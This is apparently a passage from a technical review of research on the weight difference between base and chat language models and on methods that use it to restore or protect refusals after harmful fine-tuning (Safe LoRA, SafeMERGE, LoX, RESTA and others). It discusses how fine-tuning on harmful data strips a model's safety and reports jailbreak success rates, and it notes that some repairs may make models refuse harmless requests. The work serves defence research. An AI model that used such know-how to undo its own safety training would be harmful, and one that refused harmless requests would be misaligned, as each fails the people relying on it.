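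The team concludes that current methods do not find a stable region. However, agreement across ten datasets is a strict requirement. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically nothing in common, so even an overlap of 0.17 suggests that the datasets share a core of weights. These weights could be specific to safety, or they could matter for requests that the single set of ordinary prompts did not cover.

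### Safety updates at right angles to the original weights

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained chat models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, and used no ordinary examples to preserve other abilities.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks | General knowledge | Competition maths |
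|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original chat version | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| All weights trained | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original chat version | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| All weights trained | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |

LoRA made both models much safer with almost no loss of their other abilities. In most layers it changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, so the size of the update does not explain why LoRA did less damage.

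The team's explanation is geometric. For each matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the safety update with the eight strongest of the original weights W₀, and recorded the largest cosine between them. Among the matrices with the highest values, the result was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Near 0, the update should leave the model's main computations alone. If the update is UΣVᵀ and an input x lies along the main directions of W₀, then Vᵀx ≈ 0 and

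(W₀ + UΣVᵀ)x ≈ W₀x

This is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings, because the two teams measured different overlaps. Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the weights that existed before it, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with each other. Suppose the original weights lie mainly along one direction, and a safety update and a maths update both lie along a second direction at right angles to it. The safety update then has an overlap of 0 with the original weights and 1 with the maths update, so removing the safety update's direction would also remove the maths update.

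With an overlap below 0.1, the LoRA safety updates were about as unrelated to the main directions of W₀ as random directions would be. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest of the thousands of cosines in such a comparison would be around 0.06. LoRA updates trained on finance and code overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage, so low overlap isn't automatic for LoRA. But the test covers only eight directions per matrix, and a model's abilities presumably depend on many more.

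W₀ here is already a chat model, so it includes Δ. The experiment shows that a developer can add more refusal training without much interference, but not whether the refusal training already in Δ can be removed.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that even a rank-1 LoRA update, which changes a single direction per matrix, was enough to teach reasoning models to refuse harmful requests while largely keeping their reasoning ability. They did not test jailbreaks. Full fine-tuning for the same purpose produced an update whose stable rank, a rough count of its strong directions, was about 40 to 100 in most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Training can therefore change many more directions than the behaviour needs. One direction per matrix may be enough because the model can already recognise harmful requests.

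LoRA did not work as well everywhere. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, it gave no good balance between safety and usefulness. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the damage to an existing ability is at most proportional to

(LoRA rank − rank needed) / intrinsic dimension of the existing ability

They suggest that reasoning is spread over more dimensions than instruction following, so the surplus rank harms it less. Mou and colleagues got good results with ordinary chat models, which fits this explanation poorly, although their models were larger and they used different tests.

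### What survives at one bit per weight

Compression tests Δ in another way, by discarding most of its detail. Companies that serve many fine-tuned versions of one model can save memory by storing the shared base once and a compressed difference for each version. A method called BitDelta keeps only the sign of each entry, together with one scale γ for the whole matrix:

Δ ≈ γ · sign(Δ)

The method first sets γ to the average size of the entries and then adjusts it so that the outputs match those of the fine-tuned model. If the entries of Δ follow a normal distribution, the compressed version has a cosine similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the original, and the error is about 36% of Δ's squared norm.

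Compressing the weight difference between base and chat models has little effect on standard benchmark scores. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. With BitDelta, average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests went from 69.3% to 70.0% for the Llama chat model and from 71.3% to 71.1% for Qwen3. The paper's own method, which uses a separate scale for each row or column, scored slightly above both original chat models.

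These tests are weak evidence about which parts of Δ survived, because they measure common sense and school science, which base models usually handle well too. The study includes no scores for the base checkpoints and no tests of conversation or refusal.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, did test safety, but on the weight change made by fine-tuning chat models on 100 harmful examples. On harmful requests, Llama 2 7B's harm score (again from 1 to 5) rose from 1.10 to 3.34 after fine-tuning, and compressing the weight change brought it back down to 1.13. Compressing the whole fine-tuned model with two standard methods left the score at about 3.3. The protection was much weaker for Mistral 7B, whose score rose from 2.87 to 4.68 after fine-tuning and fell only to 4.20 when the change was compressed.

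The safety that survived here came from the original chat model, whose weights stayed at full precision. Compression weakened the harmful update added to those weights. If someone instead compressed the difference between the base and chat models, refusal would be in the compressed part, and the same loss of detail might make the model less safe.

In the Llama 2 7B result, compression nevertheless separated two effects of the harmful fine-tuning, although it is a crude operation that does not target safety. The fine-tuning had also raised accuracy on trivia questions from 48.2% to 56.0%, and the compressed version still scored 53.0%. Nearly all of the harm disappeared, but more than half of the trivia gain remained. The two effects could share the same directions and still respond this differently if the harmful behaviour needed a stronger or more exact change than the trivia gain did.

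### Differences from supervised and reinforcement learning

Δ also combines training methods that change the weights in different patterns. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied SFT and RL with checkable answers separately to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same mathematics data. The weight difference from SFT was about 30 times as large as the one from RL. Both methods started from the same base, so earlier SFT cannot explain the small RL change here, as it might in the Olmo models.

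The team also reports "severe sign interference", because 44.91% of the parameters moved in opposite directions under SFT and RL. Two unrelated updates would disagree on about 50%, so this suggests that the two differences are largely unrelated rather than in conflict. When the team kept only the largest tenth of each difference, the disagreement fell to 7.1%. Most of that drop would occur even if the two sets of positions were unrelated, because only a tenth of the remaining RL entries would have a matching SFT entry, and about half of those would disagree, which gives about 5%.

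SFT and RL also made their largest changes in somewhat different places. Among the largest tenth of changes, those from RL were in the output layer about nine times as often as those from SFT, which were rarely there. These results all concern mathematics, so they do not show where either method would change the weights to produce refusal.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the singular directions of whole weight matrices before and after training. SFT rotated the leading directions substantially, while RL left them almost fixed. RL also left 36 to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for SFT. Two Llama 3 8B models trained on preferences, one with DPO, showed the same small rotations as the RL models.

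Part of the contrast follows from size alone. If σ_k and σ_{k+1} are neighbouring singular values of the original matrix, the angle θ by which an update T can rotate the top k directions satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖T‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1})

where ‖T‖ is the largest singular value of T. A small update can hardly rotate them, whatever it teaches.

Size does not explain where the RL changes occur, though. Five RL runs from one model, on different data and with different algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Scrambling the internal coordinates of certain layers in a way that left the model's outputs the same reduced the overlap in those layers to chance. The structure of the starting model therefore determines much of where RL acts, so overlap between two updates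 is weak evidence that they teach the same thing.

The contrast does not appear in every measurement. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that neither SFT nor RL noticeably changed the singular values of three kinds of attention matrix. This is compatible with a rotation, which changes the singular vectors but can leave the singular values unchanged.

Some researchers assign different roles to the strong and weak parts of an update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes RL weight differences as having one dominant direction, which the paper interprets as a switch for reasoning, and a long tail of weaker ones, which it credits with safety and robustness. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) reports that a few strong directions produce most of the behaviour learned in preference training, while the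 weak remainder does little alone but seems necessary for the full range of behaviour. If safety depends on the weak directions, keeping only the top k directions would discard much of it.

The training method may also have affected the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found between maths and harmful updates, because they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for both. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites comparisons in which SFT updates for different tasks point in similar directions, while RL updates are nearly orthogonal. Repeating Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison with RL updates would show whether maths and harmful updates still overlap as much.

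## Methods that treat the difference as a safety subspace

Several defences against harmful fine-tuning treat the directions of Δ as safe, and their papers report large drops in harmful replies. These methods also weaken or delete part of what the model learns from the fine-tuning, which could make it safer whatever Δ contains. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no separate safety subspace in Δ.

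### How Safe LoRA works

Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can weaken its refusals, even when the data are harmless. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that needs no extra data or training. For each weight matrix that LoRA has changed by an update T, it does the following:

1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights to get the "alignment matrix" V = W_chat − W_base, which is Δ for that matrix.
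2. Build a second matrix from V. The exact version is the projector P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The fast version is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between T and CT (or PT).
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace T with CT (or PT). Otherwise leave T as it is.

Hsu and colleagues assume that subtracting an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's extracts a "safety-related vector", and that updates that deviate from this vector cause the loss of safety. They use the fast version of their method by default, because its matrix took 0.009 seconds to compute, compared with 2.17 seconds for the slower version's.

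The Safe LoRA experiments applied LoRA to two matrices in each attention layer, or 64 in total for Llama 2 7B. The training data were either 100 harmful examples, those examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries, or Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' replies from 1 to 5. It also rated their usefulness from 1 to 10, except for summaries, where usefulness is the percentage overlap with a reference summary. Each cell gives the scores of the original chat model, the fine-tuned model and the model repaired with Safe LoRA.

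| Model and training data | Usefulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, harmful examples | 6.31 → 4.54 → 6.34 | 1.06 → 4.66 → 1.06 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful examples | 5.18 → 5.85 → 5.05 | 1.10 → 4.64 → 1.10 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 | 1.06 → 2.25 → 1.09 |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries and harmful examples | 34% → 51% → 50% | 1.06 → 2.63 → 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries and harmful examples | 29% → 49% → 49% | 1.10 → 1.65 → 1.27 |
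| Gemma, summaries and harmful examples | 32% → 50% → 46% | 1.03 → 3.80 → 2.21 |

On Alpaca, Safe LoRA reduced harm much more than mixing safety examples into the training data, which left the harm score at 2.04. Safe LoRA was less effective on Gemma.

The method replaced all of the matrices after training on harmful examples alone, but only 7 of 64 for Llama 2 trained with summaries, and about 35% for Llama 3. As the share of harmful data rose from 10% to 30% and then 50%, the number of matrices replaced rose from 7 to 18 and then 34. Someone who doesn't know how much harmful data a training set contains would have to find a suitable number by testing.

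### The exact projector should change nothing

In Llama 2 7B, the matrices that the team adapted have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If V is square and invertible, then

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

Multiplying T by the identity matrix I leaves T unchanged, so the similarity is always 1 and the method has no effect. If V is square but not invertible, the inverse in the formula does not exist. The difference between two trained matrices is almost always invertible, because even rounding errors give it a nonzero component in every direction.

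Yet the exact version had a large effect. It lowered the harm score of Llama 2 trained on the harmful examples from 4.66 to 1.18, compared with 1.055 for the fast version, and raised usefulness from 4.54 to 5.96. Hsu and colleagues do not explain why, and the follow-up methods below do not resolve the question.

One possible cause is numerical error. Computing VᵀV squares the ratio between V's strongest and weakest directions. If that ratio is 10,000 in V, it is 100 million in VᵀV, which is more than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can handle accurately. The computed P could then differ greatly from the identity. Software that uses a pseudoinverse may also drop the weakest directions. Measuring how far the computed P is from the identity would test both explanations.

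### The fast version mostly shrinks the update

The fast version is not a projection. If V has singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ, C multiplies the part of the update along uᵢ by

σᵢ² / ‖V‖

Doubling V doubles the factor that multiplies each part, whereas a projection would multiply each part by 0 or 1 regardless of V's size.

If V is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.3 and 0.1, then ‖V‖ is about 0.32, and C multiplies the first coordinate by 0.28 and the second by 0.03. The update (1, 1) becomes about (0.28, 0.03), which points mostly along V's stronger direction but is 80% shorter.

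The loss is probably greater in a real model. For a matrix with n rows and columns, the factors average ‖V‖/n, which is also the root-mean-square size of V's entries. The weights of a large model are typically a few hundredths, and the differences between base and chat weights are smaller still. Suppose that n is 4,096 and V's entries have a typical size of 0.002. The average factor is then 0.002. If V's strongest direction held 4.2% of its squared size, as in the SFT update that Altaf examined, even that direction would have a factor of only 0.34. An update spread evenly over all output directions would lose about 99% of its length. (These are illustrative values, and a real update may line up better with V.)

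The results for the purely harmful data look like what deleting the update would produce. Safe LoRA returned Llama 2 to almost exactly the original chat model's scores, including an attack success rate of 3.03% for both. Llama 3's usefulness had risen from 5.18 to 5.85 during the harmful training, and Safe LoRA removed that gain along with the harm, lowering usefulness to 5.05. When the team trained all of Llama 2's weights instead of using LoRA, the method reduced the harmfulness score from 4.71 to 1.05, and the attack success rate was again 3.03%.

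The team's reason for replacing every matrix in this test was a second similarity measure, based on

1 / (1 + ‖CT − T‖)

The measure was much lower for the model trained on harmful examples than for the others. But if CT is close to zero, the measure depends almost entirely on the size of T. A low value then shows that training changed the weights a lot, but gives little information about the direction of the change.

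A simple control would separate the effect of shrinking the update from the effect of changing its direction. For each matrix where Safe LoRA replaces the update T with CT, the control would use sT instead, where s = ‖CT‖/‖T‖. This shrinks T by the same amount but keeps its direction. If harm and usefulness were the same as with Safe LoRA, the directions of V would add nothing at this step. Neither Hsu and colleagues nor the follow-up studies below report this control.

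### A subspace has no sign

Hsu and colleagues also computed V after replacing the base model with a chat model that they had fine-tuned on a few harmful samples. They used this V to repair a model trained on purely harmful data, and the harm scores were very close to those obtained with the base model. They conclude that users can rely on the public base and chat checkpoints.

Shrinkage explains this fall in harm more easily than the idea that the method keeps what lies in a safe subspace. If H is the change that the harmful fine-tuning made, the new V is −H. Both formulas contain V in pairs, so the minus sign cancels and −H gives the same P and C as H. A true projection onto the directions in H would therefore keep whatever a second harmful update had in common with the first.

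The same problem would exist even if Δ contained only safety. The update T = −V turns the chat model back into the base model, which removes all of its safety training. The exact projector leaves this update unchanged, so its similarity is 1, the maximum. Safe LoRA's test therefore measures whether new training acts along the same directions as post-training, but not whether it strengthens or reverses the effects of post-training.

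Because Δ also includes formatting and instruction following, new training that changes the style of replies could pass the test, while training that teaches a harmless skill could fail it if the skill is unlike anything in post-training.

### Choosing which updates to remove

Shrinkage alone does not explain the results with dialogue summaries, where replacing 7 of Llama 2's 64 updates removed most of the added harm and reduced the 17-point gain in summarising by less than one point. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the directions of V did affect which matrices the method replaced. V might therefore be useful for finding harmful updates, even if replacing them does little more than delete them.

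Many other choices might also have worked. In the test with 50% harmful data, the team replaced 34 of the 64 updates, and the model still scored 49.7% on summaries. The model evidently keeps much of the new skill when most of the updates shrink.

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, took the step from shrinking to deleting. They keep the same V and give the formula for the exact projector, but use it only to measure the distance

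d = ‖T − PT‖

They then delete the updates of the ten layers with the largest distances. They rescale d into a score called E-DIEM, but the rescaling appears to use the same constants for every layer, so it should not change the ranking. They also test a variant that replaces the selected updates with their projected versions. The table gives attack success rates after training on summaries and harmful examples.

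| Model | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | Ten updates projected | Ten updates deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.5% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 70.5% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 25.6% |

Deleting the updates worked about as well as projecting them, with summary scores that differed by no more than one point. This comparison is the closest available substitute for the missing control. Whatever remained of the update after projection made little difference to safety or usefulness.

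Selecting layers by Safe LoRA's cosine gave mostly the first and last layers of Llama 2, while selecting them by distance gave layers throughout the network. Both choices restored most of the lost safety, so it may not matter much which layers are selected. Deleting ten layers at random would test whether V is necessary.

As with Safe LoRA, an exact P would be the identity for every square matrix, so the distance d would be zero. If the computed P instead removed most of each update, d would be close to the update's length, and the method would delete the largest updates.

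Some of the paper's numbers are reasons for caution. It reports a harm score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1. Deleting 20 updates instead of 10 should also have brought the model closer to the original chat version, which had an attack success rate of 5.2%, but the rate rose from 6.9% to 8.6%. Still, if the main results hold, a developer can restore much of a model's safety by discarding a few LoRA updates, which would be useful even if V contained no information about safety.

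### Adding new safety training to the selected layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, also use V only to select layers. They apply Safe LoRA's fast formula and cosine test, but combine each flagged update with one from a separate LoRA model trained on safe answers:

T_new = αT + (1 − α)T_safe

The safe model needs at most 2,500 training examples, and developers can reuse it for different tasks. The best values of α were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics, which was also the training task, and the share of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

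| Model | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Maths | 22.7% | 27.4% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| | Unsafe | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| | Unsafe | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | Maths | 58.4% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| | Unsafe | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 54.6% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
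| | Unsafe | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

Three of the four models gave fewer unsafe replies after SafeMERGE than their original chat checkpoints did. Undoing the fine-tuning could at best return a model to its original level, so any improvement beyond that must come from the new safety examples. SafeMERGE therefore depends much less than Safe LoRA on what Δ contains. If V mixes safety with formatting and helpfulness, SafeMERGE may select the wrong layers, but it still adds safety training to them.

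Djuhera and colleagues argue that V's directions matter for selecting layers. When they chose layers by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, Llama 3.1's accuracy in mathematics fell to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its replies were unsafe. This is some evidence that the choice of layers matters. But the original chat model scored 73.8% before any mathematics training, and it is unclear why adding a little safety training to some layers would lower accuracy so far below that. Ao and colleagues also selected layers by a distance measure and found no such drop.

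For Qwen2, the team also compared a V built using the base model with one built using a model tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections were identical. They add that an off-the-shelf instruct model is "not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their main experiments, where V is the difference between the public instruct and base models. They do not specify which two checkpoints they subtracted in each case. The agreement between the two versions resembles what Hsu and colleagues found with their harmfully tuned model. It could mean that both differences contain the same safety directions, or that the result does not depend much on how V is built.

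### Gradual shrinkage

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink parts of each update by different amounts instead of replacing the whole update. They take the strongest directions of V that together hold 95% of its squared size, on both the output and the input side. With projectors P_L and P_R for the two sides, an update splits into four blocks:

T = P_L T P_R + P_L T(I − P_R) + (I − P_L)T P_R + (I − P_L)T(I − P_R)

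The first block lies within V's strong directions on both sides, and the method keeps it unchanged. It multiplies each other block b by

γ_b = 1 / (1 + E_b/E_ref), with E_ref = E_first + 0.05 E_total

where E is squared size. Finally, it approximates the result with a matrix of the original LoRA rank.

Suppose the first block holds 10% of an update's squared length, the two mixed blocks 20% each and the last block 50%. Then E_ref is 0.15. CSULoRA multiplies the mixed blocks by 0.43 and the last block by 0.23, leaving the update at about 45% of its original length. It therefore also needs a control that shrinks the whole update evenly.

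The protected block may not be narrow either. If V is as spread out as Altaf's SFT update, a 95% cutoff would keep more than half of the directions on each side. The protected block, which lies within both sets, would then cover more than a quarter of the weight space.

The team trained two chat models on 1,000 unsafe answers and 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions. They measured instruction following on IFEval and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no typical refusal phrase.

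| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | Attacks | Gemma 3 4B, instructions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

Safe LoRA failed completely on Llama but worked well on Gemma, both at the default threshold of 0.5. At the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used for summaries, Safe LoRA replaced so few updates that it hardly differed from plain LoRA. Safe Pruning LoRA failed on both models, so the good results that Ao and colleagues found do not hold for this training data.

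With CSULoRA, successful attacks almost disappeared, while Gemma kept all of its gain in instruction following and Llama kept more than half, so the method did more than return the models to their starting points. Shrinking the whole update evenly might produce the same result if unsafe behaviour needed a stronger change than instruction following did. This may have happened when Liu and colleagues compressed a harmful update to Llama 2.

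The choice of task may also favour the method. Teaching a model to follow instructions is a main purpose of post-training, so V should contain directions that help with it. If Δ mixes safety with instruction following, keeping V's directions would protect the skill that the team measured. Performance might drop more on a task less like ordinary chat training.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who are more cautious about V than Hsu and colleagues, call its main directions "practical proxies" and acknowledge that these may also reflect learning unrelated to safety. They also note that counting refusal phrases does not show whether a reply is harmful.

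### Strengthening the difference before fine-tuning

The methods so far repair a model after someone has fine-tuned it, which is no help if that person wants the harmful version. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, instead change the model before its release so that later training does less damage. Their method extrapolates only the strongest directions of a weight difference D:

W_LoX = W_base + D + α U_k U_kᵀ D

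The columns of U_k are the k strongest output directions of D. To choose k, the team added more and more of these directions to the base model until its attack success rate was within one percentage point of the aligned model's. For their main model, six directions per matrix were enough. They set α to 1.25, which multiplies the part of D along those directions by 2.25.

To obtain D, the team trained the Llama 2 7B base model themselves instead of using Meta's chat checkpoint. They used DPO on up to 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about both helpful and harmless answers. D therefore excludes Meta's supervised fine-tuning and its much broader post-training. But it mixes helpfulness with safety, and because training started from a base model, it probably also includes some of the changes the model needed to answer as an assistant.

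The table shows attack success rates after further fine-tuning, without and with LoX, for models aligned on either a large or a small share of the preference data.

| Further fine-tuning | 65,600 examples | 22,500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% → 0% | 47% → 13% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52% → 7% | – |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32% → 9% | 69% → 56% |
| Training the model to take on an obedient identity | 84% → 42% | 69% → 81% |
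| 100 harmful examples | 63% → 9% | – |

LoX helped in all of these cases except the obedient identity with the smaller preference set, where it made the model less safe. The models learned mathematics almost as well with LoX as without it (36.5% and 37.1% accuracy for the larger preference set). Longer training at higher learning rates also weakened the protection. For the most helpful models trained on Dolly, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without LoX and 33% with it. For mathematics at the highest learning rate, LoX gave no benefit in the first and sixth rounds of training and made the model less safe in the second.

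Perin and colleagues explain the effect by the share of the total weight change that lies along the top k directions,

R = ‖U_k U_kᵀ M‖ / ‖M‖

where M is D before fine-tuning and D plus the new update afterwards. This share fell during fine-tuning, and models that kept more of it stayed safer. But adding almost any unrelated update lowers R, because it increases ‖M‖ more than the part along six chosen directions. LoX also raises R by construction. If the top directions of D have size 3 and the rest has size 4, R is 0.60, and multiplying the top part by 2.25 raises it to 0.86. The correlation with safety is therefore weaker evidence for a safety subspace than it first seems.

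Comparing different values of k gives better evidence that the strongest directions are special. Extrapolating all of D, much as Zheng and colleagues did in ExPO, made the model produce meaningless text at lower values of α than extrapolating a few directions did. A low-rank version always gave the best protection, although it needed 100 directions for the obedient identity. Even the low-rank method produced nonsense with one Mistral model until α was reduced to 0.5.

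These results show that strengthening a few directions can protect this DPO model, but they don't show that the directions affect only safety. The team chose k by attack success rate alone, so the same six directions might also make the model answer as a helpful assistant or refuse harmless requests more often. Strengthening six random directions by the same amount, or the top six from training without safety examples, would show how much the safety content of D matters.

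Applying LoX to a public base and chat pair would be a different experiment. If the top directions of Δ mostly reflect SFT, as they probably do in the Olmo models, extrapolating them might strengthen the reply format or instruction following more than refusal.

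## Building a safety vector from a narrower comparison

Subtracting a base model from a chat model gives a vector that includes formatting and instruction following, because the base model lacks both. Subtracting a model that already has those skills should give a vector more specific to safety. Several teams have tried this, differing mainly in how closely they match the two models.

### Subtracting a chat model that has lost its safety

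Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models Are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, which restores the safety of a fine-tuned chat model by adding a vector to its weights. They decided against the ordinary difference between base and aligned models because it "encodes both the safety as well as helpfulness aspect". Instead, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 7B's chat checkpoint so that it lost its safety but, they argue, kept its helpfulness and general skills. Their safety vector is

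s = W_chat − W_unsafe

Both models can read the chat template and follow instructions, so most of the weight changes behind those skills cancel.

The repair assumes that fine-tuning on a new task makes a useful change t and also moves the model backwards along s:

W_tuned = W_chat + t − λs

Adding γs then gives

W_tuned + γs = W_chat + t − (λ − γ)s

If γ equals λ, only the useful change remains. But λ is unknown and presumably varies between models, and the team used γ = 0.5 for all of them. If γ is larger than λ, the repaired model ends up further along s than the original chat model and may refuse too much.

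The team fine-tuned the chat model on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics. GPT-4 then judged the answers to harmful questions from three existing benchmarks. After LoRA-type tuning, RESTA lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1%. After full fine-tuning, it lowered the share from 9.2% to 1.5%, about the same as for the original chat model. (The 5.1% includes an extra step called DARE, which sets a random 30% of the task update's entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Without DARE, the share was 6.2%.)

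Task performance fell by an average of 2.41% after LoRA-type tuning and 0.47% after full tuning. These are relative losses, both equal to less than one percentage point. The largest loss was in programming, at two of 164 problems. The vector also partly worked in Vietnamese. After LoRA-type tuning, it reduced unsafe answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

### What this contrast still mixes in

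RESTA's vector is one fine-tuning update with its sign reversed, so it includes everything the fine-tuning changed. If the unsafe copy also learned a more agreeable tone or a different way of opening its replies, adding s also pushes a model away from those habits.

The copy also learned to comply, which is different from losing the ability to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its internal harm signal largely unchanged. The vector may therefore consist mostly of reluctance to answer. Adding such a vector would make a model safer on harmful questions, but it could also make the model refuse harmless ones more often, which the main experiments did not test.

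The safety vector may also encode the topics of the small training dataset. The dataset's questions came from CatQA, the team's own benchmark of 550 harmful questions, so the good results on CatQA partly reflect training on the same benchmark's questions. The three other benchmarks are a better test, although some of their topics overlap with CatQA's.

How little RESTA reduces task performance also depends on how unsafe the model has become. Bhardwaj and colleagues used models that had become less safe through training on ordinary data. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested RESTA on a model fine-tuned on harmful data. Increasing the vector's strength raised the share of safe replies from 10.5% to 74.4%, but at the strengths needed for this, a different model's score on summarising dialogues fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

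TRACE trains a safety update instead of obtaining one by subtraction. It simulates a model's gradual loss of safety and, at each stage, trains a LoRA update to restore refusals while preserving ordinary answers. The update gave 99.7% safe replies and left the summary score at 50.4%. When the team left ordinary examples out of either part of the training, accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell to 24.7%, about chance. The team leaves over-refusal on borderline requests to future work.

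### Keeping only the strongest directions

If RESTA's vector mixes safety with unwanted changes, filtering it might help. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, computed a similar vector s and kept only part of it. To choose that part, they ran the chat model on 128 harmful requests together with its own refusals and recorded the outputs of each weight matrix. They standardised these outputs, took their SVD and kept the r strongest output directions, U_r. The filtered vector is

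s′ = U_r U_rᵀ s

They also gave extra weight to the strongest directions. Unlike Safe LoRA's directions, which come from a weight difference, these come from activations on harmful requests.

The number of directions depends on an entropy rule. If pᵢ is the share of the squared size in direction i, the method keeps directions until

H_r / H_n > η, with H_r = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_r log p_r)

where H_n is the same sum over all n directions and η is a chosen threshold. Suppose four directions hold 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the squared size. The first two hold 75% of the size but only 57% of the entropy, so with a threshold of 70% the rule keeps three directions, whereas a rule based on size would keep two.

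The team tested LSSF on chat models fine-tuned to sort questions by topic, with some harmful examples in the training data. The table shows the results.

| Model | Repair | Task accuracy | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 63% | 4% | 12% |
| | RESTA | 25% | 33% | 62% |
| | LSSF | 64% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| | RESTA | 63% | 94% | 81% |
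| | LSSF | 68% | 100% | 99% |

The comparison puts RESTA at a disadvantage because the team added RESTA's vector at full strength, twice what Bhardwaj and colleagues used. Llama's low accuracy suggests that the full-strength vector damaged the model, and a lower strength might have worked better.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that filtering removes something harmful. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but lowered its instruction-following score on IFEval from 81.7% to 35.0%. When they added only the part of this weight change that remained after filtering to the original model, it still refused 98% of the time and scored 81.9% on IFEval. DARE also preserved the refusals, but its IFEval score was only 45.9%.

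It is less clear that the kept directions are specific to safety. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof, but it assumes that changes irrelevant to safety will not be among the strongest directions. The SVD ranks directions by the size of the outputs, and a model given a harmful request also has to process its grammar and the chat template, so some of the strongest directions may reflect that processing. Choosing the directions from 128 harmless requests would test the assumption.

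The "low-rank" part may not be very small either. With a 90% threshold, two matrices in the same layer of Llama 3.1 differed by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions kept, so at least one matrix kept more than 30% of its directions.

### Cancelling what two training runs share

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, compare two fine-tuned copies of a model instead of one copy and the original. They first have the model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for a trait, and again under one that asks for its opposite. They then train one LoRA copy on each set of answers, without the system prompts, and subtract:

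w = W₊ − W₋

They then add or subtract w as in task arithmetic, and call this *contrastive weight steering*.

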